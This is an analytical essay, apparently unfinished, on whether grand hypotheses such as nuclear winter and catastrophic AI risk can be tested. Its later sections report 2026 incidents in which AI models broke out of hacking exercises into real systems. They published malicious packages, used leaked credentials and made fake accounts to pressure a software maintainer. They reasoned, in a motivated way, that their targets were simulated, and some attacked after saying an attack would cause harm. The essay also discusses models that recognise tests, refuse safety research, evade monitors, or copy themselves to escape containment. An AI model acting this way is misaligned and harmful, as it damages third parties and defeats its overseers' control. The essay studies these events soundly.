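Public attention to the effects of nuclear war often had little to do with how strong the evidence was. In the mid-1970s, the press took little notice of the warning that nuclear war could damage the ozone layer. Jonathan Schell made the danger famous in a series of articles in 1982, when the peace movement was growing. According to Martin, the case for it had largely collapsed by then, because both superpowers had moved to smaller warheads that would send less nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere.

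Publications on nuclear winter followed a similar pattern. Scouras and colleagues counted selected policy papers and scientific studies that traced a war's effects from smoke to climate. The number peaked soon after 1983, fell to one or two a year by 1987, and dropped to almost nothing between 1994 and 2006. This gap arose because the Cold War had ended, governments saw no practical policy that followed from the results, and the subject had a reputation for being political. It was not caused by a refutation, as improved models in the early 1990s still showed land cooling by 10 to 20 degrees after a large war.

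In the 1980s most of the funding for nuclear winter research came from governments, including the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. After 2007, several studies relied on foundations and campaign groups such as the Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons. Readers who worry about the interests of a weapons laboratory have as much reason to check the assumptions in those studies.

Alan Robock and colleagues titled their 2023 history *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, a much larger claim for the research. Some evidence supports it. Martin thought that Soviet scientists close to Mikhail Gorbachev had used nuclear winter to influence disarmament proposals, and Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that the models had been a great stimulus to act.

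But leaders often give high-minded reasons for decisions they also had other reasons to make, and Gorbachev needed to reduce military spending. Governments also used nuclear winter to support policies they already favoured. Ronald Reagan cited it to argue for missile defence, the Soviet government to promote its own arms control proposals, and Australia to defend its alliance with the United States. The START treaty of 1991 still allowed each superpower 6,000 long-range warheads, far above the threshold Sagan had proposed for the whole world. Scouras and colleagues found "no definitive evidence" that the research had much effect on arms reductions. The research may well have encouraged Gorbachev, but to show that it changed policy, historians would need something like a record of Soviet leaders changing a negotiating position because of it.

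The research has had a clearer influence on countries without nuclear weapons. Ross says the climate danger was an important part of the case for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Martin's history is a reason for caution about crediting the research even here, because some of these countries had been demanding disarmament long before the nuclear winter research began.

### The theories nobody remembers

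Historians write about Gaia, nuclear winter and the asteroid hypothesis because these ideas became famous, so they are a poor sample of sweeping hypotheses. According to Brysse, people had proposed hundreds of causes for the extinction of the dinosaurs by 1980, some serious and some silly. If there were 300, and a historian compared the one that succeeded with one notorious failure, half of the historian's sample would have succeeded, but only one in 300 of the original ideas. Experts did wrongly doubt the Alvarez team, who were outsiders, but that is little evidence of the next outsider's chances.

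Hindsight also affects how people describe the doubters. The palaeontologists' objections would look admirably careful if the crater had turned out to be 10 million years too old, but because the impact is now well established, people are tempted to put those objections down to wounded pride. Histories also tend to leave out mistakes that nobody corrected, such as abandoning a good idea and never returning to it.

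A fairer study would begin with every speculative claim published in a few journals in one year, including the dull ones. The researchers would decide beforehand what counted as success, and have people who didn't know the outcomes rate each claim on the evidence available at the time. They could then see whether anything about the claims, or other scientists' first reactions to them, predicted which ones held up.

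## Can the argument for catastrophic AI risk be tested?

Hindsight can't yet help anyone judge the argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This is also a grand systems hypothesis. It combines claims about computer science, economics, politics and the nature of goals, and nobody can safely run the decisive test. In outline, the argument goes as follows:

1. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so a capable system may acquire goals that nobody intended. This is misalignment.
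2. Whatever its goal, a system can usually achieve more with extra power and resources, and achieves nothing if people switch it off. Most goals therefore give it reasons to gain power and resist correction.
3. A system sufficiently more capable than people would succeed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a strong version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare training to evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but also left them with a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to foresee. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), quotes them as saying that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Yudkowsky and Soares also think engineers will get only one try, because engineers can test their methods only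 on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work on a system that could.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out a more cautious version. People find it hard to say exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. AI systems are likely to adopt goals such as self-preservation, because these help with almost anything else. Their abilities may grow very quickly if each improvement makes the next one easier. People who then try to correct a system may meet resistance. If the system has become superintelligent by that point, they would find it virtually impossible to regain control. (Swoboda and colleagues treat the danger that people will misuse AI, for example to make weapons, as a separate matter.)

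*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that most AI doomsday scenarios compound assumptions. This is a serious problem for the strong version of the argument but a much smaller one for the cautious version, which requires less confidence in each step. Suppose the conclusion needs five steps to hold. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, someone must be about 99% sure of each step, assuming the earlier ones hold. To give it a 10% chance, they need only be about 63% sure of each.

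### From the self-evident to the untestable

Kirchner found five claims under the name Gaia, and the AI argument divides in a similar way.

| Claim | Can anyone test it in advance? | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained systems sometimes do things their developers did not intend | Yes, and it has passed | Systems that did what their developers meant, even in unfamiliar situations |
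| Power and survival are useful for most goals | It is mostly a matter of logic | A demonstration that most goals a trained system might have need little of either |
| Capable systems will seek power or resist correction | Yes, in existing systems | Systems that have the chance and don't take it, however capable they become |
| Developers won't find and remove dangerous goals in time | Partly | Correct predictions of how new systems will behave, and repairs that still work in stronger ones |
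| A far more capable system would overcome all human resistance | Only on a small scale | Weak supervisors who reliably contain stronger systems that are trying to escape |
| Almost any such system would kill everyone | No | Humanity's survival after somebody had built several |

The first claim is close to self-evident. For example, an AI trained on the boat-racing game Coast Runners learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The second claim is only that power would be useful. A chess program would win more games with more computers, but it never tries to get any, because nothing in it represents the world beyond the board. So the third claim needs its own evidence, and the Coast Runners example is hardly any evidence for the last.

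Most of the disagreement seems to be about the middle of the table. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to pick out the reasoning in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what would cause what, but seldom about current facts.

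Two of the guests were the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. They agree that human extinction is unacceptable and agree about the state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail, and researchers can test that prediction. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more. If he is right, nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but that doesn't show that disaster is likely, since nobody can guarantee the permanent safety of aircraft either.

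Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and the language models had to infer about a third of the causal claims because the speakers left them unstated. Still, evidence could narrow a dispute about causes and forecasts, at least for people who are undecided.

### The charge that nothing could refute it

In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the fear of AI catastrophe unscientific. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know the danger was getting close.

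Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu develop this charge. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer. But their case is better than a demand for proof, because they say it would be unreasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares for evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence. They ask instead for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, and call one that doesn't "functionally unfalsifiable".

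Barnett and colleagues mainly complain that good behaviour by AI systems never seems to count as evidence against the argument. They say that millions of people use these systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers repeatedly trained the systems to sound friendly, so friendly talk is little evidence of what is going on inside them. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

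The comparison isn't quite fair, because people know a great deal about colleagues, including that very few are poisoners, and nobody has spent months rewarding this colleague for looking generous. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that friendly talk is weak evidence. But they also cite bad behaviour in support of their theory, so good behaviour has to count at least slightly against it.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a system has dangerous goals. You have a test that would expose such goals 30% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the system passes, the probability falls to:

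(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 0.41

After five independent passes, the probability that the system is dangerous would be about 14%. If dangerous systems pass every time because of the same blind spot in the tests, the later passes add no evidence and the probability stays at 41%. So people can reasonably disagree about how strongly good behaviour counts as evidence of safety. They can investigate this by deliberately hiding dangerous goals in systems and measuring how often the tests find them.

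The bad behaviour can also be read in two ways. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these are distinctly human, and give Hitler as an example. As with Popper's drowning child, the list supports neither theory until somebody names a behaviour that one of them rules out. But Barnett and colleagues can't comfortably argue both that the record favours human drives and that the rival theory is untestable, because a record that can favour one theory over the other can also test them.

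Their complaint about history is harder to answer. They say Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about alignment long before today's language models, but predicted neither these models nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way. Afterwards the two said that their theory had always been compatible with these developments. Lakatos would have called that a sign of a degenerating programme.

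### Predicting the end but not the path

Defenders of the argument often reply that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A beginner who plays a chess champion will lose, though nobody can predict the exact moves. *The Limits to Growth* defended its graphs in a similar way.

The chess comparison helps support the claim that a far more capable system would win a conflict with people, but not the claim that there would be a conflict. People can predict the result of a chess game because they have records of a huge number of games. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99%, and anyone can check this against the records. Nobody has a record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. The rules of chess also give the players opposite goals, whereas the argument about AI has to establish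 that people and AI would be in conflict.

Yudkowsky and Soares need a prediction more like one about a lottery. A ticket-holder can't predict the winning number but can predict that it won't be theirs. In the same way, if very few of the possible goals are safe for humans, an unpredictable goal will almost certainly be unsafe.

The number of possible unsafe goals shows that training will probably produce one only if training resembles a random draw. Suppose only one of a million possible goals is safe. A random draw would have a one-in-a-million chance of picking it, but if training makes that goal a million times likelier than each of the others, the chance is about 50%. Counting possible goals therefore shows very little about the risk unless we also know how strongly training favors safe ones.

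Barnett and colleagues think training strongly shapes an AI system's goals. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the usual method of training, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They consider it closer to how a person learns from an upbringing, and note that someone raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This is a good objection to the comparison with evolution, but it doesn't establish that training produces the right goals, because an upbringing can also teach a child to behave well only when the parents are watching. Experiments could help to decide this, because researchers can train many systems in slightly different ways and see how far their behaviour in new situations follows the training.

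The essay by Barnett and colleagues also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader objected to their insistence that only empirical evidence counts. The reader has a point, since physicists relied mainly on theory to rule out a runaway fire in the atmosphere. But nobody has a comparable theory of AI systems' goals.

The claim that engineers get only one try is also partly testable. Barnett and colleagues point out that there are many levels of power between helpless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through such stages, giving people time to notice problems and fix them, as happened with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about enslaved dragons that will roast their masters once grown, whether they grew quickly or slowly. The story can show that gradual growth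 might not help, but not how likely that is. Daisyworld similarly showed only that a planet might regulate itself. Gradual growth helps if failures show up early and the repairs carry over to stronger systems, and researchers can check both with each new generation. If repairs that worked on one generation kept failing on the next, that would be evidence against Barnett and colleagues' view.

A prediction that nobody can test yet may still be true, but its supporters can't claim to have evidence for it. This lack of evidence is a serious problem for anyone who is nearly certain that AI will be catastrophic or nearly certain that it will be safe, but much less of a problem for someone who puts the danger at 10% and wants to take precautions.

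### Regression to the inscrutable

In the podcast episode *David Thorstad*, Pierson and Gibert interviewed the Vanderbilt philosopher about a pattern he calls "regression to the inscrutable". When people examine a proposed danger and it turns out to be small, those who feared it move on to vaguer dangers that are harder to examine. His main target is effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Thorstad admires its work on poverty and disease, but he thinks it moved to causes with less evidence behind them when it turned towards the far future and the risk of extinction.

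Something similar can happen within a single argument. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, who helped devise the formula for flawed arguments, put the chance that a natural pandemic will permanently ruin humanity's prospects by 2100 at 1 in 10,000. Thorstad (2023) examines his reasons in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*. Ord accepts that fossils are strong evidence against a high risk of extinction from natural disease, because humans and similar species have lasted so long. He concludes that most of the remaining risk must come from a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover. Fossils provide no evidence about that, and Thorstad, who writes that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", complains that Ord gives no real argument for it either.

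A commenter on a different part of his post, about amateur biologists, argued that even if their work were certain to be very dangerous in 2085, nobody could have empirical support for this now, because 2085 hasn't happened yet. That is true, but the same argument would excuse any claim about 2085, including a reassuring one, for lacking empirical support.

The pattern can arise without anyone being evasive. Suppose ten possible dangers each look 10% likely, and researchers can study only five of them properly. Most of those five will turn out to be false alarms, and their probabilities will drop to nearly zero, while the other five stay at 10%. People will then worry most about the dangers they understand least, which is reasonable given what they know. Thorstad's pattern is therefore a reason to expect that fears about AI would shrink if people understood it better, but it doesn't show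 that people should already be less worried.

It would be more damaging if nothing ever changed the overall estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 20% could list the scenarios that make up the 20%. If critics then showed that half of those scenarios couldn't happen, and the person kept the estimate at 20% by citing scenarios not yet described, Thorstad's charge would be fair.

### Would science notice the danger?

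In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what a model would need before people could use it to judge whether the argument is right. They start from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a school that rewards teachers for exam results may get better results but worse teaching. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any stated goal to the extreme would make humanity extinct. They take no position on whether it is true.

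They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure it will reach the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now, the Moon will move, and the rocket is too slow to get there first. To check Bob's argument, they need a model that includes the direction of the rocket, a moving Moon and the time the journey takes. The model can be inaccurate in many other ways. But if the Moon stands still in it, it can't tell them whether Bob is right, however precise it is. (Even a model with all three features may fall short. It might leave out the width of the Moon, for instance.)

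Kovarik and colleagues then do the same for AI.

| Step in the argument | What a model needs | A model without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can't specify exactly what they value | Things such as "human" and "harm" that consist of simpler parts | A game with two actions called "help" and "harm" |
| A wrong goal gives an AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings | Surroundings that it can alter or take apart | Gather Town, a virtual meeting place full of inert objects |
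| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | An outcome that represents human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant part of the universe with no people in it |
| A powerful AI would get round any restrictions | At least one way round them | A model of the Earth inside the game Minecraft |

For the last step, they imagine people trying to contain a powerful robot by drawing a chalk circle around it and telling it to stay inside. The robot might persuade someone to act for it, copy itself to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or do something its makers never thought of. A model must allow at least one of these.

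They add two general conditions. First, somebody must have designed or chosen the model because it at least roughly resembles the real thing. Chess, for example, is not a good model of a war between two medieval kingdoms. Second, to prove anything rigorously, an outstanding team of experts must be able to find strategies in the model that they can show are the best or nearly the best. Experts can do this for some kinds of poker, but not for the real world.

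The conditions conflict, because the four in the table make a model more complicated and so harder to solve. Researchers could run experiments instead of seeking proof, but the most informative experiments might require very powerful AI, which would increase the danger if there is one. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods". If so, theorists could fail to find the danger even if it existed, so their failure would not show that AI is safe.

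Kovarik and colleagues present this as a possibility and don't prove that every suitable model is too hard to solve. The limit also depends on who does the solving, and AI systems that can prove difficult theorems should raise it. It may help more to divide the problem, as they suggest. Researchers on nuclear winter learned a lot by studying fires, smoke and climate separately. Similarly, an experiment can test whether an AI will copy itself to avoid a restriction without including an outcome that represents extinction. But the separate results are hard to combine. If one system seeks power in one test and a different system evades its supervisors in another, nobody has shown that a single system would do both.

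A limit on AI as general as the one that ruled out a fire in the atmosphere would make detailed models unnecessary. But it would have to hold against strategies nobody has thought of, and the last step of the argument relies on such strategies.

The hypothesis concerns goals pursued to the extreme, so even proving it would leave the practical question open. Every bridge collapses under a heavy enough load, but an engineer needs to know how heavy. Kovarik and colleagues leave out how much optimisation would cause a disaster and whether any real system could reach that level.

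### Rules for claiming that a system is safe

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) addresses a more practical difficulty in testing claims about AI safety. Safety researchers have to show that a system won't do something even when somebody is trying to make it, whereas most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, for which one good demonstration may be enough.

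Showing that a system rarely fails takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 uses in a row without a failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Testing that directly would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years of continuous flight, so they rely on analysing how the parts can fail. Navaie mentions the aviation figure only as an analogy, because AI researchers lack a long record of failures and a full list of what can go wrong, and their systems keep changing.

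Navaie proposes eight principles. Researchers should:

- register their hypotheses in advance, and release code and data unless this would be dangerous;
- report failures and conflicts of interest;
- claim no more than the evidence supports;
- commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim;
- keep data and models in a form that others can use;
- publish critics' attempts to break a result alongside the result;
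- keep an up-to-date register of what they don't know;
- label conjecture as conjecture.

Following these rules would make claims about safety easier to check, but it would not certify that any system is safe. As a first look at current practice, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was very small, and Navaie classified the papers alone. Even so, the statistical upper limit for the share of papers citing an independent check was about 28%, so such checks are probably uncommon.

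The principles should also apply to claims of danger. Navaie wants people to treat every safety claim as if it were false, and warns that "an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", meaning that a system may behave well to hide its goals. This can be right in the limited sense that, among systems with dangerous goals, those that pass a test are more likely to be deceptive. But a pass and a failure can't both make dangerous goals more likely, because then the test could only lead to one conclusion. Researchers could prevent this by registering, before they test a new system, which results would lower their estimate of the danger and by roughly how much. Barnett and colleagues could do the same for results that would raise theirs.

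## What experiments, incidents and forecasts show about AI risk

Researchers can experiment on weaker versions of the AI systems that people fear, whereas they cannot create a small nuclear winter to study. They can run the same test on a current AI system hundreds of times, then change one detail and run it again. In 2026 they could also study real incidents in which several AI systems attacked other people's computers during exercises that should have been harmless.

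### Exercises that reached the real internet

Before AI companies release a system, they test how well it can hack. In one common exercise, the system has to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by the American AI company Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models left such an exercise and broke into real systems. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

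In the worst incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all owned by security firms that check new packages. One firm's machine leaked login details, which the model used to get into that firm's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, broke into other people's accounts, and stopped when it recognised its mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to end its task.

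Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other incident as serious. Only about 9 million of the records contained signs of internet access that called for a closer look, and few of those can have involved a model told to hack something, so the odds of such an incident aren't simply four in 481 million.

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Mythos 5's written reasoning during its work had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's researchers showed each piece of evidence the model had seen, on its own, to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system,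 whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the incident.

The researchers also went back to points in the session, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue with simulated responses. When they added stronger evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It carried on in about 45% of runs with or without the stronger evidence. A line stating that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

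The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the exercise came last in its input, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

### The British replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had its own incident in July 2026. In this case the internet connection was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions to find out what they can do, and that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, there were 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges.

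Mythos 5 accounted for many of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says it caused no real-world harm.

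The institute then replayed the attack, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, describe:

1. They stopped the record just before the model submitted the malicious code. By that stage of a long task, the model was working from a summary of what it had done so far.
2. They added up to 16 statements to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real.
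3. In some runs they let the model continue, with another program inventing the outside world's responses. In others they asked it about the maintainer and what the exercise allowed.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section that said DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 runs out of 25. Six of the seven models tested this way, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would cause real harm.

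Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the institute found, from any model, favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task, but admit their evidence for the cause is indirect.

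Anthropic stopped most of the attacks in its replays with one plain statement, whereas the institute's 16 statements stopped none. The incidents differed, so the comparison is loose, but where the statements appeared may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its statement directly in front of the model, while the institute's were in a long summary of work already under way.

Two organisations analysed the same British incident and published separately, which is more checking than Navaie found for any of the ten alignment papers he sampled. However, they shared transcripts and discussed their findings while they worked, so their agreement is not fully independent.

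### A hundred invented challenges

To find out whether the attack was a fluke, the institute built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Each model received a hacking exercise with a named target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason it gave when it held back |
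| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
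| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but the last column shows that GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might not find it difficult.

Critics can fairly call the setting contrived, because the models had been told to hack, had found no working solution so far and had no safeguards. Those conditions are far from ordinary use, where Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely. The 60% figure doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 misbehaves for its customers. It may even be high for a hacking exercise, since in the institute's real tests the same model took unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 21% of runs. But the behaviour isn't limited to invented scenarios, since the researchers wrote theirs after it had happened for real.

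A harder problem is that models sometimes detect that a scenario is invented. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated. A model that attacks a target it has correctly identified as imaginary is still breaking its instructions, but it might not attack a real one. The institute therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of its analysis of the replays.

The newer Claude models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the problem behaviour fell from 60% to almost nothing because Anthropic fixed it or because its later models are better at recognising tests and behave well when they do.

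When Anthropic re-created its worst incident as a test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The institute's figures were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Both sets of researchers found that the newer models behaved better, but the rate depends so heavily on the scenario that any quoted figure needs a description of the test.

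In the institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to take part in safety research. The lack of confirmed sabotage is evidence against the view that current models secretly work against their developers, but its strength depends on how likely the test was to detect sabotage.

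### What the incidents are evidence for

The incidents are most relevant to the claim that capable systems will seek power or resist correction. During its session, Mythos 5 looked for email accounts, a phone number and money to pay for the number, because it needed them to finish a small exercise. This is a modest example of the power-seeking that the argument about AI risk predicts.

Anthropic found that in all four of its incidents the models were still trying to complete the exercise, worked alone and never tried to hide their actions from the company. The fake accounts in the British case, however, were meant to deceive the maintainer. Mythos 5 usually stopped when somebody told it to at the right moment. The incidents are not examples of a system that seeks power, and they provide no evidence that a far more capable system would defeat all human resistance or kill anyone.

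These results do help with the dispute about how much an AI system's friendly behaviour proves. Yudkowsky and Soares now have better support for distrusting what models say, because several models gave the right answer when asked and then did the opposite. But pushing hard to finish a job and making bad excuses for cutting corners is not very alien, and Barnett and colleagues could reasonably say that a person might do the same.

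It is less clear whether developers will find such problems in time. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. One of its monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. However, Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests. The company also found that biased reasoning had become less common in its recent models, but it could not identify a single cause, so it can't be sure that the improvement will last.

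### What the forecasters said

Neither tests nor incidents give the probability of a catastrophe. In 2022, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute organised the best-known attempt to estimate it, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They recruited 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) and 80 specialists in particular dangers. The participants made forecasts, then spent months trying to persuade each other.

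The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Their estimates for an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity were about 2% and 12%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

In 2025 the institute scored the short-term predictions that had come due. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%.

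The result is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the superforecasters did, and anyone whose low estimate of extinction risk depended on slow progress should raise that estimate. But the result doesn't show that the specialists are also closer to the truth about extinction, because the speed of progress doesn't settle whether powerful systems would be dangerous or whether people could control them.

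Good scores on ordinary questions are also very weak evidence of skill with rare events. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is 50% and a forecaster says 60%, the mistake adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the score on average. If the true chance is 0.38% and the forecaster says 3%, the mistake adds only 0.0262², or about 0.0007, so a forecaster could overstate every rare danger eightfold and still score very well.

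Waiting until 2100 won't do much to show whether the superforecasters or the specialists made better forecasts. People can compare the forecasts only if humanity survives, and the superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.62% while the specialists gave it 97%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1.

### Should governments use these numbers?

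In the 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They considered three ways to justify a forecast. An insurer can count past car crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. AI extinction has no past cases and no comparable theory, which leaves only personal judgment, and putting a number on a judgment makes it look more exact than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a government that restricts what people may do owes those people better reasons. They did not oppose all precautions, and preferred policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low.

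The blogger Scott Alexander had defended this use of probability a few months earlier, in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argued that a probability is a short way of saying how unsure somebody is, and that good forecasters have proved accurate on events that happen only once. About a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance do happen.

Alexander is right that one-off events can have meaningful probabilities, and officials who refuse to name a number still act as if the risk were high or low. But the forecasters built their records mostly on questions where a fifth of the predictions can come true within a few years, so those records can't show whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate of the chance of extinction.

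For some decisions, the difference between 3% and 0.38% doesn't matter. A precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking at either probability. One that costs a hundredth of the loss is worth taking at 3% but not at 0.38%, and Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest for decisions like this.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the difficulty starts earlier, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The teams would repeat this process to reduce the number of disasters that remain unimagined.

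The proposal borrows from an American insurance programme that asks insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium through Atlanta, given a particular street corner and wind speed. Insurers can work out those losses from their policies because the exercise assumes the bomb goes off, but they can't look up the probability of an AI disaster in the same way. The scenarios may be the more valuable half of the proposal, because the American panel of 1975 needed someone to think of smoke, and Anthropic needed someone to think of a badly configured exercise with no permitted solution.

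### A panel with a short shelf life

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest AI equivalent to the nuclear winter panels. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the second full edition, with contributions from more than 100 experts, appeared in February 2026. That edition concluded that current systems lacked the abilities they would need to escape human control, and that experts disagreed about how likely this was to change. It also warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, a problem that later made the British results hard to interpret.

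AISI's incident happened five months after that edition came out, so the experts could not have included it. Even so, a reader in December 2026 would find some of the most relevant evidence missing. Nuclear winter panels had more time, because wood burns as it did in 1985. Their smoke estimates could go out of date only when somebody made better measurements or when cities and arsenals changed. AI systems change between editions. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. If it doubles every four months, a ten-month-old report describes systems that could manage tasks less than a fifth as long as those today's systems can complete.

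### Evidence that outsiders may see but not publish

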